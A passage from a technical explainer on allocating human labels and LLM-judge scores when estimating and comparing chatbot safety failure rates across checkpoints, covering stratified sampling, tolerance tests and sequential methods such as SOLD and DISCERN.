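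| Stratum | Responses flagged | Failures among flagged | Failures among unflagged | Human labels, flagged | Human labels, unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 5.85% | 15.4% | 0.1% | 80 | 115 |
| Ambiguous | 13.5% | 66.7% | 1.2% | 68 | 100 |
| Copyright | 39.0% | 92.3% | 6.6% | 56 | 81 |

The gain is largest for plainly harmful requests, where each human label is now as informative as 3.7 labels from a uniform sample. The judge is a poor substitute for human labelers on these requests, but it narrows down where most of the failures are.

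Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues used a similar split in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* to check how well language models agree with people about which search results are relevant. They tried stratifying by several measures of the judge's confidence, but the judge's label was the best predictor of the judge's mistakes. Stratified sampling reduced the number of human labels needed for a given margin of error by up to 85%.

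The unflagged group is the weak point of this design. People have an 88% chance of finding no missed failures among 115 unflagged responses to plainly harmful requests. If they find none, the usual confidence interval is too narrow, as it is for a pilot with no discordant pairs. The true failure rate in that group could still be as high as 2.6%, at 95% confidence, which would add 1.7 points to A's overall rate. A developer who trusted the judge completely would label no unflagged responses, which would make the problem worse. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) similarly concludes that valid inference in ranking models requires continued human labeling unless the judge is perfect.

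### What happens with real judge scores

Many judges give a probability instead of a yes/no label, which allows finer strata. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sorted responses into ten groups by score and measured how much each further step helped. Their data came from three human preference datasets and from 19 systems that answered questions with cited evidence. People had already labeled all the data, so they could reveal a few labels at a time and compare each estimate with the true average.

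Score strata alone gave most of the benefit. For one question-answering system, the mean squared error was nearly three times as high without them. After stratification, even the best possible values of λ lowered the error by only 1.0% to 5.3%. Estimating a λ for each stratum from the labels raised the error on the preference data by 3% to 9%, because each stratum had too few labels for a good estimate.

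Neyman allocation based on the judge's confidence had much more varied results. It lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems. In the best case the error fell by almost half. People rejected every answer in that system's five lowest-scoring strata, so few labels were needed there. In the worst case the error rose by 72%. The judge scored the answers in that system's top stratum as almost certainly supported, so the rule cut the stratum's sample from 25 labels to five, but people agreed with the judge on only 77% of those answers.

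Overconfidence in the judge often increased the error. When the researchers pushed the judge's probabilities closer to 0 or 1, the error rose in 26 of 27 cases. Moving the probabilities toward the middle lowered the error in 20 cases, partly because the allocation became closer to proportional.

For each of the 19 systems, Liu, Zou and colleagues used about a fifth of the labels for a pilot and allocated the rest based on its results. This gave a larger error than allocating the rest by the judge's confidence. Averaging the two allocations beat the confidence-based one for 17 systems, but the usual 95% confidence intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. The researchers recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata. Developers with human labels from earlier, similar tests can use them to check whether uneven sampling would have helped.

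### Comparing two checkpoints

For a paired comparison, people label both checkpoints' responses to each sampled prompt. The true difference in scores is y_B − y_A, the judge's difference is z_B − z_A, and the correction is (y_B − y_A) − λ(z_B − z_A). The number of human-labeled pairs in each stratum should be proportional to the stratum's weight times the standard deviation of the correction within that stratum.

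Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derive the variance for this design. When judged pairs are plentiful, the share of human labels saved equals the squared correlation between the true and judged scores. In the running example, if the judge's errors on the two responses are independent, using the judge saves 9% of the labels on plainly harmful requests, 37% on ambiguous ones and 51% on copyright requests. For checkpoint A alone, the savings were 13%, 56% and 73%.

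The judge helps less here because pairing has already canceled the failures that both checkpoints share, while the judge's errors on the two responses add up. For the same reason, pairing helps less when a judge is used. The table shows the standard error of the difference, in percentage points, with 1,000 human labels and the best allocation for each design.

| Labels used | Separate prompts | Shared prompts |
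|---|---|---|
| Human only | 1.259 | 0.829 |
| Human and judge, best λ | 0.905 | 0.697 |

With human labels only, using separate prompts raises the variance by 131%. With the judge's help, it raises it by 69%.

Gao and colleagues found the same pattern on six sets of machine translations with human scores. For translations from Czech to Ukrainian, using separate texts instead of shared ones raised the variance by an average of 56% with human scores alone and 33% when automatic scores were added. For Chinese to English, the increases were 128% and 102%. Shared texts were better in at least 92% of comparisons on every dataset. The results could differ for safety labels, because failures are rare while translation scores vary on nearly every text.

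They also warn that the ordinary significance test can give too many false positives with few human labels, because it relies on noisy estimates of the variance and of λ. A safety-test stratum with only two or three discordant pairs would have the same problem.

The developer can again reduce the standard error by choosing which pairs people check. Each stratum can be split into pairs where the judge flags only A, flags only B, or gives both the same label. Neyman allocation across the resulting nine groups lowers the standard error to 0.516 points. The smallest difference the test can reliably detect falls to 1.4 points, from 2.3 with human labels alone.

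Human labelers should check both responses in a pair even if the judge flags only one. Liu, Zou and colleagues allocated labels separately for each of their 19 systems, according to the judge's confidence in that system's answers. Most individual estimates improved, but the average variance of the differences between systems rose. About 80% of the increase came from a loss of covariance between systems, which pairing relies on to make differences more precise.

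This approach uses human labels much more efficiently than correcting each checkpoint and stratum by Rogan–Gladen. With 1,500 human labels and 2,000 judged pairs, the Rogan–Gladen correction gave a standard error of about 2.1 points. If people instead use the same number of labels on both responses in 750 of those pairs, the prediction-powered estimate has a standard error of 0.61 points. Most of that precision comes from the human labels, since the same 750 pairs would give 0.68 points without the judge.

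### Measuring harmful content at Pinterest

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that Pinterest has run every day for more than a year to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Existing safety models give each item a risk score, and the system is more likely to sample items with more views or higher scores. A language model labels the sample, and the system divides each result by the item's sampling probability so that risky items do not count for too much in the estimate.

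In three policy areas, this sampling found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone, but the estimates were not necessarily 6 to 11 times as precise. If the risk score were the exact probability of a violation, sampling in proportion to views times risk would be no more precise than sampling by views, for the same reason that allocating prompts by expected failures removes the benefit of stratification. Neyman's rule would sample roughly in proportion to views times the square root of risk, which the adjustable exponent in Pinterest's formula allows. In a simulation with an exponent of 1, the confidence intervals were still narrower than when sampling by views, but the simulated scores varied much less than the true risks.

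Pinterest's system uses 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day per policy area, enough to detect relative changes of 5.0% to 6.5%. Few developers could afford that many human labels. At Pinterest, people label only a reference set and a random part of each day's sample to monitor the language model's error rates. Dobi and colleagues describe the Rogan–Gladen correction as an option but leave it out of the production estimate to keep the measure simple.

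The reported rates therefore still contain the judge's bias. Dobi and colleagues found that, in many policy areas, daily fluctuations came less from sampling error than from inconsistent labeling and shifts in the topics people posted about. When labeling is the problem, the team revises the judge's instructions and has people check selected items. The random items that people already label each day could also supply a y − z correction if the calculation accounts for each item's probability of being sampled.

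## When minimum variance is the wrong goal

Every allocation so far was chosen to minimize the variance of D̂, the estimated overall difference. A developer deciding whether to release checkpoint B usually also wants to know whether B got worse at anything in particular, whether the increase in its failure rate is small enough to accept, how many times more often it fails, and whether testing can stop early if the answer is already clear. For some of these questions, the best allocation is very different from the minimum-variance one, and for others it is almost the same.

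### Regressions that cancel out

Suppose new training lowers the failure rate on copyright requests from 40% to 30%, but raises it from 10% to 11.5% on ambiguous requests and from 1% to 2% on plainly harmful ones. With the weights in the running example, both checkpoints fail on 6.7% of the population, so D is zero. But B complies with twice as many plainly harmful requests as before, and a more precise estimate of D would only make the developer more confident that nothing had changed.

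Published safety scores can also rise in some categories and fall in others. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes the model as on par with its predecessor. The model's score on harassment rose to 0.822, while its score on extremism fell from 1.000 to 0.925 (higher is better). Its score on hate also fell, to 0.868, but OpenAI attributed this to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

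OpenAI adds that most of the regressions were not statistically significant, which may be due more to the size of the test than to the model. A score of 0.925 corresponds to 49 safe answers out of 53, and OpenAI's extremism scores for later models, reported in August 2026, also fit a set of 53 prompts (0.943 and 0.906, for example). If the set has 53 prompts, the new model failed on four that its predecessor handled safely. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.125 for four discordant pairs that all go the same way. Significance at the 5% level requires at least six such pairs, or a drop of about 11 points.

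OpenAI used this test in May 2026 to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with the previous production model. It called the two models "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" in every category except gore and disallowed sexual content. With so few prompts in a category, a model can be noticeably worse without the difference being statistically significant.

### The same precision in every stratum

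If the developer cares about each stratum's difference separately, the natural goal is to give them all the same standard error. The variance of one stratum's estimated difference is T_h²/m_h, where T_h is the standard deviation of the paired score and m_h the number of pairs. Setting these variances equal gives

m_h = m × T_h² / Σ T_k²

This rule omits the weights and uses the squared standard deviation instead of the standard deviation. *A representative sampling plan for auditing health insurance claims* (2007) derives it for insurance audits. *Strategy to select most efficient RCT samples based on observational data* (Shi and Lin, 2022) gives the same rule for choosing participants in a clinical trial.

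In the running example, the rule assigns 95 pairs to plainly harmful requests, 601 to ambiguous ones and 1,304 to copyright requests. Each stratum then has a standard error of 1.21 percentage points, compared with 0.40, 1.17 and 2.01 under Neyman allocation. However, the standard error of the overall difference rises from 0.41 points under Neyman allocation to 0.89.

The two goals don't always conflict this badly. Shi and Lin point out that the rules coincide when each stratum's weight is proportional to its standard deviation. That condition fails in the example, where the stratum with 70% of the weight has the smallest standard deviation.

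Equal precision in percentage points is also a strange goal here. An error of 1.21 points is small next to a copyright failure rate of 40%, but it is larger than A's failure rate on plainly harmful requests. With 95 pairs in that stratum, the developer would expect only 1.3 discordant pairs and have a 26% chance of seeing none.

### Minimum precision and compromise allocations

A less drastic approach is to limit each stratum's standard error and minimize the overall variance within those limits. If the limit is 1.5 percentage points, Neyman allocation already meets it for plainly harmful and ambiguous requests. Copyright requests need 0.19/0.015², or 845 pairs, and Neyman's rule can divide the remaining 1,155 between the other two strata.

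Shi and Lin suggest another compromise, with sample sizes proportional to W_h^k T_h^(2−k). Setting k to 1 gives Neyman allocation, 0 gives equal precision, and the developer can choose any value in between. The table shows the results for 2,000 pairs, with standard errors in percentage points.

| Allocation | Pairs (harmful / ambiguous / copyright) | Stratum standard errors | Overall standard error |
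|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 891 / 639 / 470 | 0.40 / 1.17 / 2.01 | 0.41 |
| Limit of 1.5 points per stratum | 673 / 482 / 845 | 0.45 / 1.35 / 1.50 | 0.44 |
| Shi and Lin's compromise, k = 0.5 | 344 / 731 / 925 | 0.64 / 1.09 / 1.43 | 0.52 |
| Equal precision | 95 / 601 / 1,304 | 1.21 / 1.21 / 1.21 | 0.89 |

The limit cuts the copyright error by a quarter but raises the overall error by only 7%, because variance rises slowly near the optimum.

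Statistical agencies have long had this problem, since they publish figures for regions or industries as well as for the whole country. They often set precision requirements for these figures and look for the smallest sample that meets them all. *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* (2012) solves this numerically for Canadian retail data. *More with Less* (2026) uses a version called Bethel allocation, which limits the coefficient of variation (the standard error divided by the quantity being estimated) to 3% for the national figure and 8% for each domain.

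Limits on the coefficient of variation suit retail sales better than rare failures. Estimating A's 40% failure rate on copyright requests with a coefficient of variation of 8% takes about 230 responses, but estimating its 1% rate on plainly harmful requests equally well would take about 15,500. Such limits make even less sense for the difference between two checkpoints' failure rates, because that difference may be zero. A developer comparing checkpoints should set limits in percentage points, which can vary by stratum.

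If no limit seems natural, the developer can say how much each result matters. Choi and colleagues note that proportional and Neyman allocation both solve the same general problem, minimizing a sum of terms a_h/m_h, for which the best sample sizes are proportional to √a_h. We can use this for a mixed goal. Let the developer give each stratum's own variance a priority P_h and the overall variance a priority G. The sample sizes should then be

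m_h ∝ T_h √(P_h + G W_h²)

As G grows, this approaches Neyman allocation. *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* also weighs domain errors against the national error, but uses more complicated estimators. It finds that making sample sizes proportional to a power of the stratum sizes can be nearly as good as the full optimum if the exponent is chosen well.

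The simplest compromise mixes equal and proportional allocation. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* discusses it as a remedy for areas that get almost no sample under proportional allocation. In the example, an even mix gives 1,033, 533 and 433 pairs. It requires no knowledge of T_h, and its overall variance is only 2% above the minimum, though that is partly luck. The copyright error is still 2.1 points, so the mix doesn't help a developer who is worried about that stratum.

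### Many strata and many tests

A developer who tests every stratum separately risks false alarms. With 16 policy areas, independent tests at the 5% level and no real change in any of them, the chance of at least one significant result is 56%.

The usual fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 16 tests then needs a result about 2.96 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. To keep an 80% chance of detecting the same difference, a stratum needs about 84% more pairs.

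Whether to correct for multiple tests depends on how the results are used. If one significant regression is enough to block a release, false alarms accumulate and the correction makes sense. If B may be released only after passing a separate safety test in every stratum, no correction is needed, because a checkpoint that is unsafe in one stratum still has to pass that stratum's test. However, this rule can reject good checkpoints. A checkpoint with a 90% chance of passing each of 16 independent tests passes all of them only 19% of the time.

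### When the ratio matters

Increases from 1% to 2% and from 40% to 41% are both one percentage point, but the first doubles the failure rate. Some safety standards therefore use ratios. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, compares a system's rate of violating responses with that of a reference system. The grade is Very Good if the system's rate is at most half the reference rate, Good if it is less than 1.5 times, Fair if it is less than three times, and Poor otherwise. Excellent instead requires that at most 0.1% of responses be violating. Each system gets an overall grade and a grade for each type of hazard.

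If checkpoint A were the reference, B would be rated Fair on plainly harmful requests, where its failure rate is 2.0 times A's, Fair on ambiguous requests (1.5 times) and Good on copyright requests (1.25 times). B would be rated Good overall, with a failure rate 1.4 times A's. Plainly harmful requests have the largest ratio but the smallest increase in percentage points.

A ratio changes the best split between checkpoints when each gets its own prompts. *Quantifying Treatment Effects* (2024) derives the large-sample variance of a ratio from two separate groups. For failure rates, dividing that variance by the squared ratio gives

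(1 − p_A)/(n_A p_A) + (1 − p_B)/(n_B p_B)

For estimating the ratio of the two failure rates, the best sample sizes are proportional to √((1 − p)/p), so the checkpoint that fails less often gets more prompts. On plainly harmful requests, A should get 59% of the prompts, compared with 42% under Neyman's rule for a difference in percentage points. *Is 1:1 Always Most Powerful?* (2025) makes the more general point that the best split in clinical trials depends on both the effect measure and the choice of statistical test.

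With shared prompts, the effect is on the strata. The logarithm of stratum h's ratio has a variance of approximately

(b_h + c_h) / (m_h p_hA p_hB)

where b_h and c_h are the chances that only B or only A fails. Apart from m_h, this comes to 70 for plainly harmful requests, 6 for ambiguous ones and 1 for copyright requests. To know all three ratios equally well, the developer would need 1,818, 156 and 26 pairs, almost the reverse of the allocation for equal precision in points. Each 95% interval would then run from the estimated ratio divided by 1.47 to the ratio multiplied by 1.47. The overall difference would have a standard error of 1.00 points, worse than under any allocation in the table above.

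Neyman allocation leaves the ratio of failure rates on plainly harmful requests uncertain by a factor of 1.73. If the true ratio is 2.0, a typical interval would run from about 1.2 to 3.5, which is from Good to Poor on AILuminate's grading scale.

None of this matters much if the developer wants only the ratio of the two overall failure rates. Neyman's rule then applies to the score y_B − R y_A, where y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise and R is the overall ratio. This gives an allocation of 847, 646 and 507 pairs, close to the original, and the 95% interval for R is about 1.27 to 1.55.

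### Testing against a tolerance

A release decision rarely requires B to be exactly as safe as A. The developer can set a tolerance ε, the largest increase in the failure rate they will accept, and release B only if the data rule out a larger increase. The estimated increase plus 1.645 standard errors must be below ε, which limits to about 5% the chance of approving a checkpoint that exceeds the tolerance.

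A tolerance test reverses the burden of proof of an ordinary significance test. A developer who releases B whenever there is no significant difference is more likely to approve a bad checkpoint with a small sample than with a large one. Under a tolerance test, a small sample makes approval harder.

Minimum variance is still the right goal when the tolerance is on the overall difference and the budget is fixed. Suppose ε is one percentage point and B's true failure rate is the same as A's, though the two disagree on as many prompts as in the example. B would pass about 77% of the time with Neyman allocation, but only 30% with equal precision in every stratum.

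The split with the smallest variance doesn't always give the most powerful test. *Are adaptive allocation designs beneficial for improving power in binary response trials?* (2011) studies how to split a sample between two groups. In large samples, Neyman allocation is best for detecting differences that shrink as the sample grows. For a fixed difference, the split that makes the chance of error fall fastest as the sample grows can be more even. With Poisson-distributed counts averaging 1 and 2, Neyman allocation gives the first group 41.4% of the sample, while the fastest-falling-error split gives it 47.1%. For yes/no outcomes, the latter split is close to equal, and the paper recommends an equal split for power, which was already the sensible default for comparing checkpoints for other reasons.

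Tolerances can also differ between strata. If B has to pass in every stratum, the developer can give each test about the same chance of success by making m_h proportional to T_h²/ε_h². With tolerances of one point for plainly harmful requests, three for ambiguous ones and five for copyright requests, the sizes are 890, 623 and 487 pairs. These are almost exactly the Neyman sizes, so Neyman allocation is a reasonable design for a developer with these tolerances. An unchanged B would have about an 80% chance of passing each test, but only about a 50% chance of passing all three.

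### Why repeated looks break an ordinary test

Labels arrive gradually, so a developer may test after each batch and stop once the result is significant. Each additional test increases the overall chance of a false positive. If the checkpoints are equally safe and the developer tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, the chance of a significant result at some point is about 14%. With ten batches it is about 19%.

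Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, describe an ordinary confidence interval as using its whole error budget at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence spreads the budget over every possible sample size, so the developer can check the interval after every label and stop at any time. This makes the interval wider, and much of the extra width comes from covering sample sizes that no developer will ever reach.

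Their own method, the confidence horizon, covers only a limited range of sample sizes. If the developer first checks the results at 200 pairs and will never test more than 2,000, the interval has to be valid only between those two points, so it can be narrower than a confidence sequence. Depending on its shape, a confidence horizon is a continuous version of either Pocock's or O'Brien and Fleming's method, which clinical trials use for a small number of planned looks. With five looks, Pocock's method requires a result at least 2.41 standard errors from zero at each look. O'Brien and Fleming's method requires much stronger evidence at the early looks but only 2.04 standard errors at the last.

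Confidence horizons are large-sample approximations, so they do not help when a stratum has two or three discordant pairs. Mathis and Waudby-Smith apply them to experiments that use adaptive Neyman allocation, so an evaluator can combine early stopping with Neyman's rule. This combination becomes a problem when the test has strict error guarantees and a judge chooses individual prompts.

### SOLD and the cost of a confident judge

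SOLD (Sequential Decisions with Optimal Labelling Designs), which Zhou and colleagues released in November 2026, decides whether an update improved a model's accuracy, worsened it or changed it by no more than a tolerance. Human labels arrive one at a time and the aim is to need as few as possible. The outcome Y is the same three-way score as before, with 1 meaning that only the new version is right. The method works as follows:

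1. For every prompt x, a judge gives the probabilities of the three outcomes. They imply a predicted outcome m(x), and μ is its average over all prompts.
2. SOLD draws a prompt at random, sampling some prompts more often than others. Let r(x) be the prompt's sampling rate relative to uniform sampling.
3. A person labels the prompt, which gives a one-label estimate of the change in accuracy, Z = μ + (Y − m(x))/r(x). This is a prediction-powered estimate.
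4. SOLD bets on the result. To show that accuracy improved by more than ε, it starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + β(Z − ε), where β is the size of the bet.
5. Three similar bets run on the same labels, one for a worsening and two that together show that the change is within the tolerance.
6. When a test's wealth reaches 40, it rejects the claim it is betting against. SOLD stops once the rejections settle which of the three decisions is right. Otherwise it updates the sampling rates and the bets and draws again.

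If accuracy did not improve by more than ε, the bet in step 4 is fair at best, and a gambler in such a game has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever multiplying their money by 40. A wrong decision requires this to happen in at least one of at most two such games, so its probability is at most 5%, no matter when the developer stops.

The guarantee also requires that the wealth never become negative. SOLD therefore has to choose a bet that it could afford to lose on any prompt with any label. Let h(x) be the downside of a prompt, the furthest that Y could fall below the judge's prediction. The bet in step 4 then has to satisfy

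β × (ε − μ + max h(x)/r(x)) ≤ 1

A single prompt with a large downside and a low sampling rate is enough to keep every bet small.

Neyman allocation produces many such prompts. It calculates standard deviations from the judge's probabilities, so it rarely samples prompts on which the judge is confident. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two prompts. On the first, the judge assigns a 99% probability that only the new version is right, so the standard deviation is 0.157 and the downside is 1.985. On the second, it assigns each version a 40% probability of being the only one that is right, so the standard deviation is 0.894 and the downside is 1. Neyman allocation samples the first prompt about a sixth as often as the second, but the first restricts the bet about eleven times as much.

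Suppose half the prompts are of each kind and the tolerance is 0.05. Neyman allocation then allows a bet of at most 0.16, while sampling in proportion to the downside would allow up to 0.95. The small bet slows the test even if the judge never makes a mistake, because SOLD has to limit the bet in case the judge does.

SOLD's design samples every prompt at least in proportion to its downside. Above that floor, it adjusts the rates until sampling any prompt slightly more would raise the growth rate of the wealth by the same amount. Zhou and colleagues prove that, as the allowed error rate goes to zero, no other test that bets on the same estimates needs fewer draws.

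### How large the difference was in practice

Zhou and colleagues simulated pools of 3,000 prompts, most of which had no difference between the versions. The tolerance was 5 points, the true change ranged from 0 to 11 points, and the judge's accuracy from 84.1% to 99.9%. They also replayed four real updates, three of Llama models and one of Mistral-7B, on MMLU-Pro, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. The table shows the average number of labels relative to SOLD.

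| Method | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling, corrected by the judge | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Design of Sawade and colleagues | 1.35 | 3.14 |
| Half Neyman, half uniform | 1.64 | 1.82 |
| Uniform sampling without a judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| DISCERN | 2.88 | 6.65 |
| Neyman | 6.49 | 9.47 |

Neyman allocation did worst in both, and a more accurate judge made it worse. In the hardest simulated case, it needed 1,426 labels with a judge that was 93.3% accurate and 2,743 with one that was 99.9% accurate. SOLD needed 518 with the more accurate judge. Replacing half of the Neyman sampling with uniform sampling removed most of the problem. A minimum sample size similarly protects a stratum whose pilot found no discordant pairs.

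Uniform sampling with the judge's correction needed only modestly more labels than SOLD, so a developer who wants to stop early could use it instead. SOLD also depends on sensible probabilities from the judge. With a badly overconfident judge, it needed almost twice as many labels as a version that readjusts the probabilities as labels come in.

Neyman allocation still gives the smallest variance when the budget is fixed and the standard deviations are right. These results don't contradict that, because they concern tests that can stop at any time and designs that choose individual prompts by a judge's confidence. They are also about accuracy rather than safety failures. Zhou and colleagues prove that their best design approaches Neyman allocation as the bets become small, provided that the judge isn't nearly certain about any prompt that needs a label.

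Strata are usually much less extreme than individual prompts. Suppose the developer in the running example uses the same kind of betting test, without a judge's predictions, to show that the failure rate rose by more than one point. Neyman allocation across the three strata limits bets to 0.63, but this limit makes no difference because the wealth grows fastest at a bet of about 0.48.

### DISCERN and updates that change little

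*Pay Only for Disagreement* describes DISCERN, a sequential method from September 2026 that can certify a model update as safe without human labels. It runs the old and new models on the same unlabeled traffic and counts how often their answers differ. Accuracy can't change by more than this disagreement rate, so DISCERN certifies the update once a confidence sequence puts the rate below the tolerance.

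If the models disagree too often for that, people label a random sample of the disagreements. DISCERN returns SAFE when the increase in errors is certainly below the tolerance and REGRESSION when it is certainly above zero. A judge can choose which disagreements people check, and a bad judge wastes labels but doesn't invalidate the verdict. When the disagreement rate is well above the tolerance, the number of labels DISCERN needs is proportional to the square of that rate, while the number needed by a method that ignores disagreement is proportional to the rate itself. If the models disagree on a tenth of prompts, DISCERN needs roughly a tenth as many labels as the other method.

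Balachandran tested this on 785 pairs of models. With a tolerance of one point, 56% of audits of acceptable updates needed no labels. Acceptable updates where the two models disagreed on more than 1% of inputs needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for uniform labeling. DISCERN caught 651 of 660 regressions of at least two points within 5,000 inputs and raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities.

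Most of these models were small classifiers, and many of the updates, such as reducing the numerical precision of the weights, changed almost nothing. Only 70 pairs were language models. These had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the researcher had fine-tuned them to classify text.

The paper excludes judged free text, which rules out most safety tests of chatbots. In those tests, the disagreement rate would be close to 100% and the free certificate would never apply. Comparing the judge's verdicts instead of the texts doesn't solve this, because two responses with the same verdict can still differ in whether they are really failures. SOLD can handle free text, but it needs more labels. In simulations, it needed 23 to 159 labels when matching answers ruled out most prompts, and 128 to 1,535 when every prompt might need a label.

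DISCERN can also give a verdict for each stratum by dividing the allowed error probability equally among the strata. In 72 audits with eight strata each, it found 89% of the strata with a planted regression and wrongly flagged three other strata. The paper leaves open whether some form of Neyman allocation across the strata would do better.

Both papers also consider a model that changes many times. DISCERN can divide one error probability across a series of updates, so that a false verdict anywhere in the series is unlikely. Small but real regressions can still add up. Ten updates that each raise the failure rate by 0.9 points would all be within a one-point tolerance, but together they would raise it by nine points. A developer can catch this by also testing each new checkpoint against a fixed older one, with a tolerance for the total increase.
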